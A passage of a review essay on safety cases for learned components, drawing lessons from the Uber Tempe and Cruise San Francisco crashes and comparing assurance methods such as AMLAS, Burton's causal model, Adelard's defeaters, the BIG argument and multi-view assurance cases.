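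About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, so Uber thought one person could both watch the road and take notes. This removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in an automated system when failures are rare. As Uber's software improved, the assumption that the operator would stay attentive would have become less reliable.

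Like the simulated brake described earlier, Uber's system relied on an attentive driver. Uber needed to test the claim that "the human operator watches the road and brakes in time when the software does not". The rule against phones would have been poor evidence, since a rule only states what people should do. A regular sample of the camera recordings would have been much better. The NTSB's 34% figure came from the same camera.

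### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its own braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car had been travelling at roughly 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo specified its pedestrian braking. But track tests by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom support the result. A standard car of the same model and year, at the same speed, either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed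 considerably before hitting it.

Uber knew that Volvo's braking system was off, but made the doubtful assumption that its own software and a human operator made up for the absence. Uber could have written this as the claim "the car is at least as well protected against collisions with Volvo's braking off as with it on". An engineer comparing the two designs could have rejected that claim without running a test, because Volvo's system would brake to soften an unavoidable impact and Uber's would not. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that both systems could stay on.

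### San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

In the San Francisco crash, on the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman who had stopped partway across a street while crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, which had nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

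Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials.

Exponent attributed the second movement mainly to a mistake about where the car had hit her. The software located collisions using the positions of tracked objects just before impact. At that moment, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and made the car pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not classify that lane as a place to stop because someone had mislabelled its edge on the map.

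Cruise's designers had guarded against one of the problems in the Tempe crash. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person, so its error about the woman's position affected its response, but its failure to classify her did not.

The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", away from moving traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The people who wrote the response rules relied on the collision software to correctly report which side of the car was hit, and on the map-makers to label the lane correctly. They also assumed that nobody was under or touching the car. To support that assumption, Cruise would have needed tests with a person too close for the lidar to see. A side camera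 showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly, then neither classified nor tracked them.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from the remote assistance staff, contractors based in Arizona. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It is unclear whether Cruise's engineers had ever relied on these staff to prevent such a movement. If they had, comparing the car's wait after stopping with the time people needed to connect would have exposed the problem. Engineers control the wait, which was 0.05 seconds, and operations staff know that connecting takes seconds.

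Experts disagree more about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid it and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. It used reaction times of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. By those figures, the one second that Uber allowed its operator was too short even for an expected hazard, unless the operator had already begun to react. Koopman holds the car to a higher standard than a human driver, because developers commonly promote automated driving for its fast reactions. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had started to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but the car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact.

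Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had already predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether they would hit each other. Its designers had in effect assumed that a collision in the next lane would not send a person or vehicle into the car's path.

Information also didn't reach everyone who needed it that night. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing that the car had moved after the impact. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. According to the law firm's report, the staff didn't know this was wrong. An engineer posted the correct account to the company's incident channel at 3:45 a.m.

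### Which of these were mismatches?

Neither the NTSB nor Exponent separated mismatched assumptions from other failures, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on their accounts. That judgement depends largely on whether another group had the missing information.

| Failure | Who had the missing information? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing between junctions | Human operators and their trainers | Possible mismatch |
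| Uber relied on an attentive operator | Supervisors who had caught others using phones | Possible mismatch, and weak safety management |
| Uber's software discarded earlier positions when a label changed | Its developers knew the rule, but perhaps not its effect | Technical design error |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it | Both companies | Weak safety management |
| Cruise's software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Possibly nobody | Technical error |
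| The map mislabelled the edge of the lane | Possibly nobody | Technical error |
| Cruise's staff drafted a false account of the crash | A contractor at the scene | Mismatch, but after the injury |

The only clear mismatch in the table did not cause the injury. The two possible mismatches in Tempe are doubtful because everyone knows that people jaywalk and look at their phones. Uber's engineers may have left midblock crossings for a later version, since the system was still in development. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. If the engineers already knew about the risk, describing it in another document would have changed little.

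The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's testing group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, without experience in safety management. A safety case could have shown the group what it was relying on, but someone would also have needed the authority to stop the tests when the evidence was poor. Some of the data scientists in the interviews lacked similar authority.

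A "technical error" can occur without a broken component. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. Koopman calls such problems functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation. A safety case might still reveal one if writing down "nobody is under the car" leads someone to ask how the car would know. Such careful analysis would help even if no other group already had the answer.

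### What accident reports leave out

Two crashes cannot show how common these failures are. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), which re-examines the Tempe crash, lists further weaknesses of accident studies. Later analysts depend heavily on the official report. They also tend to overestimate what people could have foreseen and judge decisions by their outcomes.

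Like the interviewees' explanations, the safety-case statements suggested for these crashes rely on hindsight. The claim about Volvo's braking relies on it least, because Uber knew it had removed a safeguard and could have compared the two designs at the time.

Some evidence about what would have prevented the crashes comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Uber reported that, in a simulation, its September 2018 software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. By then Uber had changed how the software classified objects, stored their earlier positions, predicted crossings and braked, so the simulation can't show how much each change would have helped.

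The Cruise investigations had narrower aims than the NTSB's. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not analyze the company's overall safety systems or culture. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators and left the safety of the cars to engineers. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that it reported at length on Cruise's internal discussions but not on those of General Motors. The table may therefore show few mismatches inside Cruise's engineering teams because of what the investigators were hired to study.

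Accident reports also contain no record of crashes that good documentation prevented. If a map-maker corrects a label after reading in a safety case that the car will use a lane edge to decide where to stop, no investigator will hear about it. The reports don't show how many companies wrote down the same assumptions and crashed anyway, either.

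## Proposed argument structures for learned components

Many of the safety-case statements that might have helped in Tempe and San Francisco concern two parts of a system at once. Several groups have proposed ways to organise a safety case so that teams must write such statements down. These design proposals show that a structure is possible and coherent, but they do not show that it prevents failures.

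AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in the most detail. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version with a worked example. AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release and then stop learning. The developers of SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake, used AMLAS for their safety case.

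### The six stages of AMLAS

Each stage has a list of activities and an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that the team fills in with its own claims and documents. The stages run alongside development, and a bad result in one can send the team back to another. The York researchers do not assign every document to a role, so the last column of the table gives each document's likely holder.

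| Stage | Main claim | Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component | Safety engineers |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements for the model preserve the intent of those for the component | Expert reviews or simulations | Safety engineers and data scientists |
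| 3. Data | The data are good enough to build and check the model | Data requirements and the reasons for them; a log of how the team produced the data; checks on the data | Data scientists; a separate assurance team for the verification data |
| 4. Model learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it passes internal tests | Development log; internal test results | Data scientists |
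| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Verification results; reasons for the choice of test data | Assurance team |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Deployment assumptions log; integration tests; monitoring | Engineers and operations staff |

During scoping, safety engineers decide what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, whatever technology it uses. They take account of other safeguards, such as a second sensor or a person who checks the output. Assumption A1.1 in the pattern for this stage is that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument for A1.1 to the safety case for the whole system.

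The team then translates those requirements into ones that data scientists can measure. In one example, a component must correctly locate pedestrians near a crossing when the car is 50 m away. For the model, this means that no rectangle it draws around a person may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person.

Data requirements cover four properties. Relevant data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use, and accurate data have correct labels. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class of object. Complete data include the conditions that could affect the model, such as rain or glare.

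Data scientists log their choices while they train the model, and verification then uses data they have never seen. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, assigns verification to a separate assurance team, which looks for difficult and rare cases and withholds them from the developers until the model is final.

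The team writes a deployment assumptions log that lists what the model relies on, including the computer hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected mix of inputs. Engineers compare the finished system with the log, and monitoring checks for violations during use. The log is similar to the descriptors that Lewis and colleagues developed after their interviews, but here it also supports a safety claim.

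### From a missed stop sign to a test in fog

Paterson and colleagues apply all six stages to a hypothetical self-driving car. The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters the junction and causes a collision. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that figure by the number of stop signs a car passes in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.

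The camera records many frames of each sign, so the car has several chances to notice it. The engineers use the frame rate, the car's top speed and its braking distance in bad conditions to set a requirement for the component. It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 m. Two further requirements limit false detections to below 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 m.

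An object detector draws rectangles on an image and does not measure distances in metres, so the data scientists combine the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its rectangles fit. Under a robustness requirement, the detector must reach the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, and hidden or damaged signs.

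This robustness requirement leads to a data requirement that the team collect images for every combination of conditions that can occur. The levels that Paterson and colleagues list give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including any that cannot occur. In the example, the team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

To test robustness to fog, the verifiers add increasing amounts of artificial fog to the images, on a scale that starts at 0. In an illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5. If fog on the car's roads normally stays below that level, the result supports the robustness requirement for fog. That requirement supports the claim that the component detects stop signs, which in turn supports the claim that the car stops at them. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's numbers less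 precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer.

The example also shows how an assumption can go unchecked. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the rest. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but it cannot meet the original requirement of 95%. AMLAS could catch this because it requires the team to show that the model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe such a check only for the position requirement.

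Other gaps depend on knowledge from outside the data science team. Somebody has to work out what thickness of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and operations staff are more likely to know how often such fog occurs. The training images in the example come from Germany, but the car will drive in the United Kingdom. The team removes road signs that do not exist on British roads. Because Germans drive on the right, the remaining signs will often be on the wrong side of the image, and the example has no data requirement about which side of the road a sign is on.

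### How much evidence is enough?

A team can fill in every blank in these patterns and still not know whether it has enough evidence. Picardi and colleagues give an example similar to the Tempe crash. In the example, earlier failures involved pedestrians pushing bicycles, so the training set must contain "sufficient samples" of them. The evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented, but the example doesn't define "sufficient" or "under-represented" numerically. More such images might have helped Uber's classifier, but they would not have stopped the software from discarding a person's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

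*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) makes the criticism more generally. It argues that safety specialists have described processes and argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers have improved individual measures of a model without making clear whether the improvements could ever add up to an acceptable level of safety. Paterson and colleagues accept part of this criticism. The questions they leave open include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective.

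One reply is that a general method cannot supply the numbers, because acceptable risk depends on the use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from the performance of an existing system, from safety standards, or from experts and users who know the setting. Once a team has a limit, statistics can answer part of the question. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives false detections in less than 1% of frames, the team needs n independent frames without a single one, where

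0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but these would be poor evidence because they all show nearly the same scene. The calculation gives the sample size, but engineers still have to judge whether the frames are independent and resemble the roads where the car will drive. Most disagreement about sufficient evidence concerns this judgement, which an argument pattern leaves to a box marked "justification".

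### Burton's causal model

Burton starts from a failure and works back through its causes. A limitation in the training data or the design leaves the model with a weakness. Some inputs expose that weakness, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing doesn't catch the error, the system may do something unsafe. A safety case can break this chain at several points, and Burton sorts the evidence into four categories accordingly. The examples below are for a pedestrian detector.

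| Category of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Share of pedestrians missed in representative tests |
| Weaknesses in the model | Whether misses occur in several successive images; whether slight changes to an image cause a miss |
| Measures during operation | Comparison with another sensor to find missed pedestrians |
| Measures during design | A better balanced training set; a narrower operating domain |

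The categories can compensate for one another. If a later check removes most false alarms, for example, designers can let the model raise more of them so that it misses fewer pedestrians. Misses are harder to catch afterwards, so the design has to do more to prevent them. In a hypothetical system where the model misses 5% of pedestrians and a second sensor finds 80% of those, the system misses 5% × 20% = 1%. But if the second sensor also works badly in the rain, the rate in the rain could be much higher, which is why Burton wants a separate argument about each class of error.

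This gives each test a purpose, which a long list of metrics does not. It still doesn't set the required values. In Burton's own pedestrian example, the developers must fill in the critical distance, the number of images and the required detection rate. Good evidence also reduces but does not remove what Burton calls the "leap of faith" from the test results to the real failure rate.

Assumptions have a precise place in this model. Burton expresses safety as an assumption–guarantee contract, a promise about the component that holds under listed conditions. For every input i,

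A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions, M(i) is the system's output for that input and G means that the output is acceptable. Nobody can prove this for every input, so in practice the requirement is a probability:

P(G | A) ≥ AC.

Among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the share with acceptable outputs must reach the acceptance criterion, AC.

The calculation excludes inputs that break the assumptions. SMIRK, for example, assumes that the radar detects every pedestrian on a collision course. Suppose the radar misses 50 of 1,000. If the camera component misses 19 of the remaining 950, its success rate is 98%, which could meet a 98% criterion, but the car as a whole has missed 69 pedestrians, or 6.9%. Burton notes that a safety case needs further arguments that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but does not cover those arguments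 in the paper.

### Adelard's built-in objections

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, produced templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that include doubts in the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into three: the requirements cover everything needed for safety, the system meets them when it enters service, and it will continue to meet them. Separate templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, learned sensors, safety monitors and later changes.

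Defeaters are written doubts that reviewers attach to the claims they threaten. Some practitioners in the interviews already used them. The team looks for evidence against each doubt. If it finds enough, it rewrites the doubt as a supporting claim, such as "additional testing covers this requirement". Otherwise, the team either leaves the doubt visible in the diagram or reduces what it claims. Adelard collected many of the doubts at two expert workshops in 2020.

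| Part of the case | Doubt | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of the network | Link more tests to the requirement, and repeat them after changes |
| Requirements | The requirements engineers know too little about machine learning | Involve machine-learning experts in the system's requirements |
| Learned sensor | The trials leave out critical situations | Introduce faults based on known incidents |
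| Learned sensor | The data change over time | Keep collecting data and reassess them regularly |
| Changes | The team lacks practical ways to control changes to the model | Release the new version in stages |

Some of these replies only reduce the doubt. More tests, for instance, do not show which part of a network implements a requirement, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that passing particular cases does not establish the general one. There is also no natural point at which to stop raising doubts. A reader who distrusts the reviewers can question their list of doubts, and evidence of the reviewers' competence must also be trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against adding disproportionate complexity, but deciding what is disproportionate again requires judgement.

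The method is better suited than a plain pattern to finding assumptions that a safety case's writers take for granted. Bloomfield and colleagues, in discussing requirements, warn against assuming that pedestrians always use crossings, and recommend recording and reviewing such assumptions. The warning came three years after the Tempe crash, so it is weak evidence of whether reviewers would have raised the point beforehand.

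Adelard's sample claims also show how far the available evidence can be from what a safety case needs. Two cameras with different software that each miss 15% of vehicles would both miss the same vehicle only about 2% of the time if their failures were independent, but fog that affects both cameras could push the figure towards 15%. Another sample claim, based on 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles of driving, is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. That limit is more than 40 times the average of about two for conventional vehicles in the United States, so it would hardly justify putting the vehicle on the road.

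### The BIG argument above the component

AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements as correct and leaves others to defend them. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe where that defence belongs. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument has three levels, and each supports the one above:

- An ethical argument concludes that the system shares out benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fairly among everyone it affects.
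- A system argument concludes that the whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both inside its intended operating conditions and when it leaves them.
- A model argument, which for a component with a specific purpose follows AMLAS, concludes that the model meets the safety requirements that the system argument gives it.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own kind of model argument, about dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

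The link between system and model is clearest in an example about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A learned system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm the patient, so the hazard analysis leads to a requirement to avoid large changes. The developers turned this into an extra penalty during training:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

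The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes up to 0.75 carry no penalty, and above that the penalty grows with the size of the change. The developers also gave the model information about the relative change in dose. Before these revisions, the model recommended large changes in 35% of 2,160 cases. Afterwards it did so in 8%, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients.

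This is a clear improvement traceable to a particular hazard, but whether 8% is acceptable must be decided at the levels above. The system argument might rely on a doctor to reject a sudden change. Habli and colleagues point out that this safeguard is weak if staff do not feel free to disagree with the system, so people's autonomy is part of the safety argument as well as an ethical principle. The ethical argument must also show that no group of patients bears the risk without sharing the benefit.

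The system argument can also include knowledge held by the deploying organisation. For example, hospital procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug through a drip, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to start, with the doctor writing the prescription later. Engineers who know only the written procedure could build a system that waits for an electronic prescription and delays treatment. Habli and colleagues recommend modelling how staff actually work before automating any of their tasks.

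They illustrate the three levels with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress, and don't follow any one system through all three. So they only sketch how a training penalty connects to a fair distribution of risk. They also acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way of regulating. They write that organisations adopt safety cases in practice because the approach looks sensible, and that more case studies are urgently needed.

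### Models that change after approval

All these arguments describe a particular version of a model, and retraining can make them out of date. Practitioners already struggle to keep safety cases for ordinary software up to date. A learned component makes this harder because retraining on new data can change the model's behaviour even in situations the developers were not trying to improve.

Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for every update and return to earlier stages when necessary. This is sound but takes a lot of work. Once developers have seen which verification images a model fails on and retrained it to fix those failures, the same images no longer provide an independent check, so the assurance team must keep finding new ones.

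Monitoring can also reveal that the original argument was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues mention that researchers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the researchers found that the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard at the design stage, so the team reconsidered its hazard analysis. Retesting the model against its existing requirements might not have exposed the problem.

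Adelard's template for changes covers the organisation as well as the model. The team argues that it has agreed on the right changes, that it will make and release them correctly, and that it can handle changes it has not foreseen. Regression tests check that a retrained model performs at least as well as the old one. With a staged release, problems affect fewer vehicles, but several versions may be on the road at once, and the safety case has to cover how they interact.

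*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) offers reusable templates for systems that change routinely. A company that builds a product on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes, so it cannot always retest before a change. Lee and colleagues propose connecting claims to live measurements and updating the safety case after each round of design or testing. One of their four patterns covers updating and redeploying a system.

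Automatic updates could keep the numbers current. If a retrained model misses more pedestrians, software can replace the old miss rate and flag the claim that the new rate doesn't support. The software is much less likely to detect that the new training images came from a camera mounted at a different height, unless somebody has recorded the height and linked it to the claim. The proposal also depends on measurements taken while the system is in use, which most of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied did not collect.

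### Systems with no known right answer

AMLAS relies on labelled data, so a tester can count how often the component is wrong. Some systems do tasks that have no agreed set of correct answers. Lee and colleagues' case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where experienced officials may disagree about the best bid.

A comparative argument has been proposed to give teams a defensible claim when they cannot calculate a system's error rate. The team claims that the new system adds no unacceptable risk compared with the existing process, rather than that errors stay below a fixed rate. Evidence might include agreement with a panel of experts or scores on a substitute task. The proposed templates distinguish this from other kinds of argument, such as those based on a risk threshold or on the cause of a behaviour, and list the kinds of evidence a team can combine.

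The comparison is the weak point of this argument. Lee and colleagues note that the existing process may never have been formally certified. If officials have long undervalued bids from small firms, a system that agrees with them will appear safe while repeating the mistake. An expert panel drawn from the same department could miss the mistake too. The team would need evidence about the existing process itself for "no worse than before" to mean much.

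Even an ordinary perception component, such as an image classifier, is hard to assess during use because, as Habli and colleagues observe, there is nothing certain to compare its output with. If a car misses a pedestrian, there is usually no record that the pedestrian was there unless another sensor or a person noticed. Live metrics can therefore look good even when they omit the most important failures.

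### Assumptions between the component and the system

SMIRK's radar assumption is a useful test of these structures because it links the camera component to the rest of the car. The table applies each proposal to that assumption.

| Proposal | Where the radar assumption would go | What the team would still need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The system description and the deployment assumptions log | That the safety case for the whole car accounts for the radar |
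| Burton's causal model | The conditions A in the contract | That the conditions hold on the road |
| Adelard's templates | A doubt, such as "the radar misses pedestrians in heavy rain" | That a reviewer thinks of it |
| BIG argument | A claim in the system argument | That the system and model arguments stay consistent |
| Templates by Lee and colleagues | A claim linked to live measurements | That some measurement reveals what the radar missed |

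The proposals are compatible, and BIG already contains AMLAS. A team could state the radar's role in the system argument, list it as a condition on the camera component's results and attach a doubt about heavy rain. This would add work and lengthen an already large document, which are problems practitioners already complain about. Linking separate arguments by contract, or showing each reader only part of them, is intended to limit these problems.

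AMLAS gives teams some help noticing such assumptions, because its deployment log prompts them to consider hardware, sensors, software and the mix of inputs. Paterson and colleagues also consider it essential that safety engineers discuss the system's context with the model's developers, since a wrong assumption about it would invalidate the safety case. These discussions are harder where the model team's responsibility ends at delivery, which Nahar and colleagues found was sometimes the case.

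The rest of the system can also depend on the component. In Tempe, the prediction software relied on the classifier to keep an object's label stable. If the engineers had never made this a requirement, data scientists could have followed AMLAS carefully and shown that the classifier met every requirement they had received. Their argument would have been valid given its assumptions, but A1.1, the assumption that somebody else had chosen the right requirements, would have been false.

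## Proposed ways to divide a safety case among its readers

A team that added all these levels, doubts and contracts to its AMLAS argument would produce a very long document. Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, mention a preliminary safety case of about 200 pages for monitoring traffic on airport runways and taxiways. Part of the argument for one unmanned aircraft had more than 500 elements, and their colleagues at NASA generated an argument with over 2,000 for a twin-engine aircraft. A data scientist looking for the case's assumptions about the training data is unlikely to read an argument that long.

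Software architects have long handled a similar problem by describing one system differently for different readers. They call a description that addresses particular concerns a view, and the reusable template for it a viewpoint. In *Enhancing architecture frameworks by including modern stakeholders and their views/viewpoints*, Moin, Badii and colleagues (2025) found that the established frameworks had viewpoints for programmers, system engineers and end users, but none for data scientists. They link this gap to the mismatches that Lewis and colleagues reported, and they surveyed 61 experts to decide what to add.

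### Views produced by a query

AdvoCATE, a tool that Denney and Pai built at NASA's Ames Research Center, keeps one complete argument in GSN. Authors label the argument's boxes with information such as the regulation a claim concerns. A reader then writes a query, and the tool displays the boxes that match.

Their example comes from an unmanned aircraft called Swift, whose nose might pitch down unexpectedly during landing. The query selects every claim labelled with a regulation, plus everything beneath those claims. It reduces a diagram of more than 100 boxes to ten, in two fragments, one about the rate of descent and one about the approach speed. Neither fragment reaches any evidence yet, and an assessor can see this much faster than in the full diagram.

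But the query also removes information the assessor may need. The view omits all eight assumptions in the full diagram, so a regulator who opens only the view won't learn, for example, that the safety case assumes the aircraft does not attempt automated landings in a crosswind. This assumption is near the top of the diagram and, like any GSN assumption, applies to everything beneath it, including the claim about approach speed.

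AdvoCATE can mark such gaps with optional "concealment nodes", which stand in for hidden parts of the argument and show how much is hidden. The published example leaves them out. The regulator would see from a count that something is missing, but not that it includes a crosswind restriction. A safer default would be for every view to include all the assumptions attached to the selected claims and to anything above them, which would add at most eight boxes in this example.

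The tool makes views easy to maintain because it stores each one as a query rather than a copy. When someone edits a claim in one view, the change appears in the full argument and in every other view. People still have to maintain the labels, however. If nobody has labelled an assumption about image brightness as relevant to operations staff, a query for that group won't find it.

*Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* (2020) extends AdvoCATE to support queries that reflect a reader's role. These queries can search the hazard log, the requirements and a description of the system's physical parts as well as the argument. To support them, the paper defines an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a field and the relations between them. The example is an underwater vehicle whose path planner contains a learned controller. One query retrieves the planner's requirements that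 deal with hazards from a stuck starboard fin or a detached port fin.

That query is more promising than a filter by job title, because it shows the planner's developers what they must do about faults in somebody else's component. But whoever writes it must already suspect that the fins matter to the planner. The 2020 version could answer such queries, but its developers had not yet built graphical views of the answers.

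### Separate cases generated from contracts

Sljivo and Gallina, in *Building Multiple-Viewpoint Assurance Cases Using Assumption/Guarantee Contracts*, start from promises between components instead of a finished argument. The contracts have the same form as Burton's contract for a learned component. Designers record which requirements each contract helps to satisfy and which evidence supports it. An algorithm then takes the requirements for one viewpoint and builds an argument from the relevant contracts:

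1. It turns each guarantee into a claim and attaches the evidence.
2. Where another component's contract satisfies an assumption, it adds a link to the argument for that contract.
3. Where nothing satisfies an assumption, it adds the assumption to the argument as counter-evidence.

The last step is the most useful one for mismatches, because an unmet assumption becomes a visible objection.

"Viewpoint" here means a set of requirements, such as those for safety or security, not a profession. Sljivo and Gallina's example is an aircraft wheel brake. For safety, the control unit must not issue a valid braking command unless the pilot has pressed the pedal. For security, it must not issue one in response to unauthorised signals. A component called the guard checks where the pedal signals come from. Its contract supports both requirements, so the same piece of argument appears in both the safety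 case and the security case. The contracts for the brake's two redundant computers appear only in the safety case.

This arrangement suits certification bodies, which usually want a case that follows their own standard. It is less useful to a data scientist and an engineer, who would both receive the safety case. A team could instead define separate requirements for each group, but Sljivo and Gallina do not try this.

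Their example also shows how the algorithm can miss a condition. The two computers back each other up, so a correct command depends on at most one of them failing. Sljivo and Gallina put this condition inside the guarantee ("if there is no double fault, the command is valid") rather than in the list of assumptions. The resulting argument has a context box explaining the condition but no claim that a double fault will not happen. They note that some contracts need processing first to extract and check such conditions. They applied the algorithm by hand because they had not yet implemented it.

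### Formal links between data, model and safety

*A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione, 2022) organises design documents rather than safety arguments, but it deals directly with consistency between views. It arranges the views in a grid where each column covers one concern, such as context, training data, the learned model, hardware or safety. The rows run from a general analysis through the concept and the detailed design to monitoring in use. Four rules connect the views, and the examples in the table come mostly from an automatic emergency brake.

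| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Each concern has views at several levels of detail | The context view first lists where pedestrians may be, and later adds their minimum height |
| Links join only views at the same level | The camera's position, in the hardware view, affects the minimum height in the context view |
| Different routes through the links must lead to the same system | Every software function must run on a processor that the hardware view contains |
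| Each link needs a counterpart one level down | A link between the security concept and the hardware must reappear in their detailed designs |

The rule about routes comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. Suppose P is a view of the software's functions, A is a view of the hardware, and Z combines the hardware with the security concept. One link, f, leads directly from P to A. Another route leads from P to Z by the link φ and from Z to A by the link π. The views are consistent if

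π ∘ φ = f,

which means that both routes give the same description of the hardware.

The links also record the reasons for decisions. In Heyn and colleagues' example, the brake has a camera detector and a lidar detector, which must work independently and therefore run on separate processors. If someone proposes years later to replace both processors with a single, more powerful one, the designer can follow the link from the hardware view to the safety concept and see why there were two. For a learned component, this record could matter more than the formula, because both detectors might pass their tests on the new processor even though they were no longer independent.

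The mathematics can only compare what people have written, so two views that omit the same fact are consistent. People must also create the links and follow them up, and all four developers who gave Heyn and colleagues feedback wanted software to help. The framework can include a hazard analysis and a safety concept, but it does not supply the argument that the evidence is sufficient.

### Three missed frames in a row

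An invented example makes these proposals easier to compare. A detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the pedestrian in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

0.07³ = 0.000343, or about 0.034%.

If the misses always occur together, the detector misses a pedestrian in all three frames or in none, and the chance of failure is 7%. That is about 200 times as high. The general formula is

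P(three misses) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

If the detector misses the next frame 60% of the time after a miss, for example, the result is 0.07 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 2.5%.

Now suppose a dirty lens raises the miss rate to 20%. If misses were independent, the chance of failure would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The real figure is probably higher, because a smear that hides a pedestrian in one frame is likely to hide the same pedestrian in the next.

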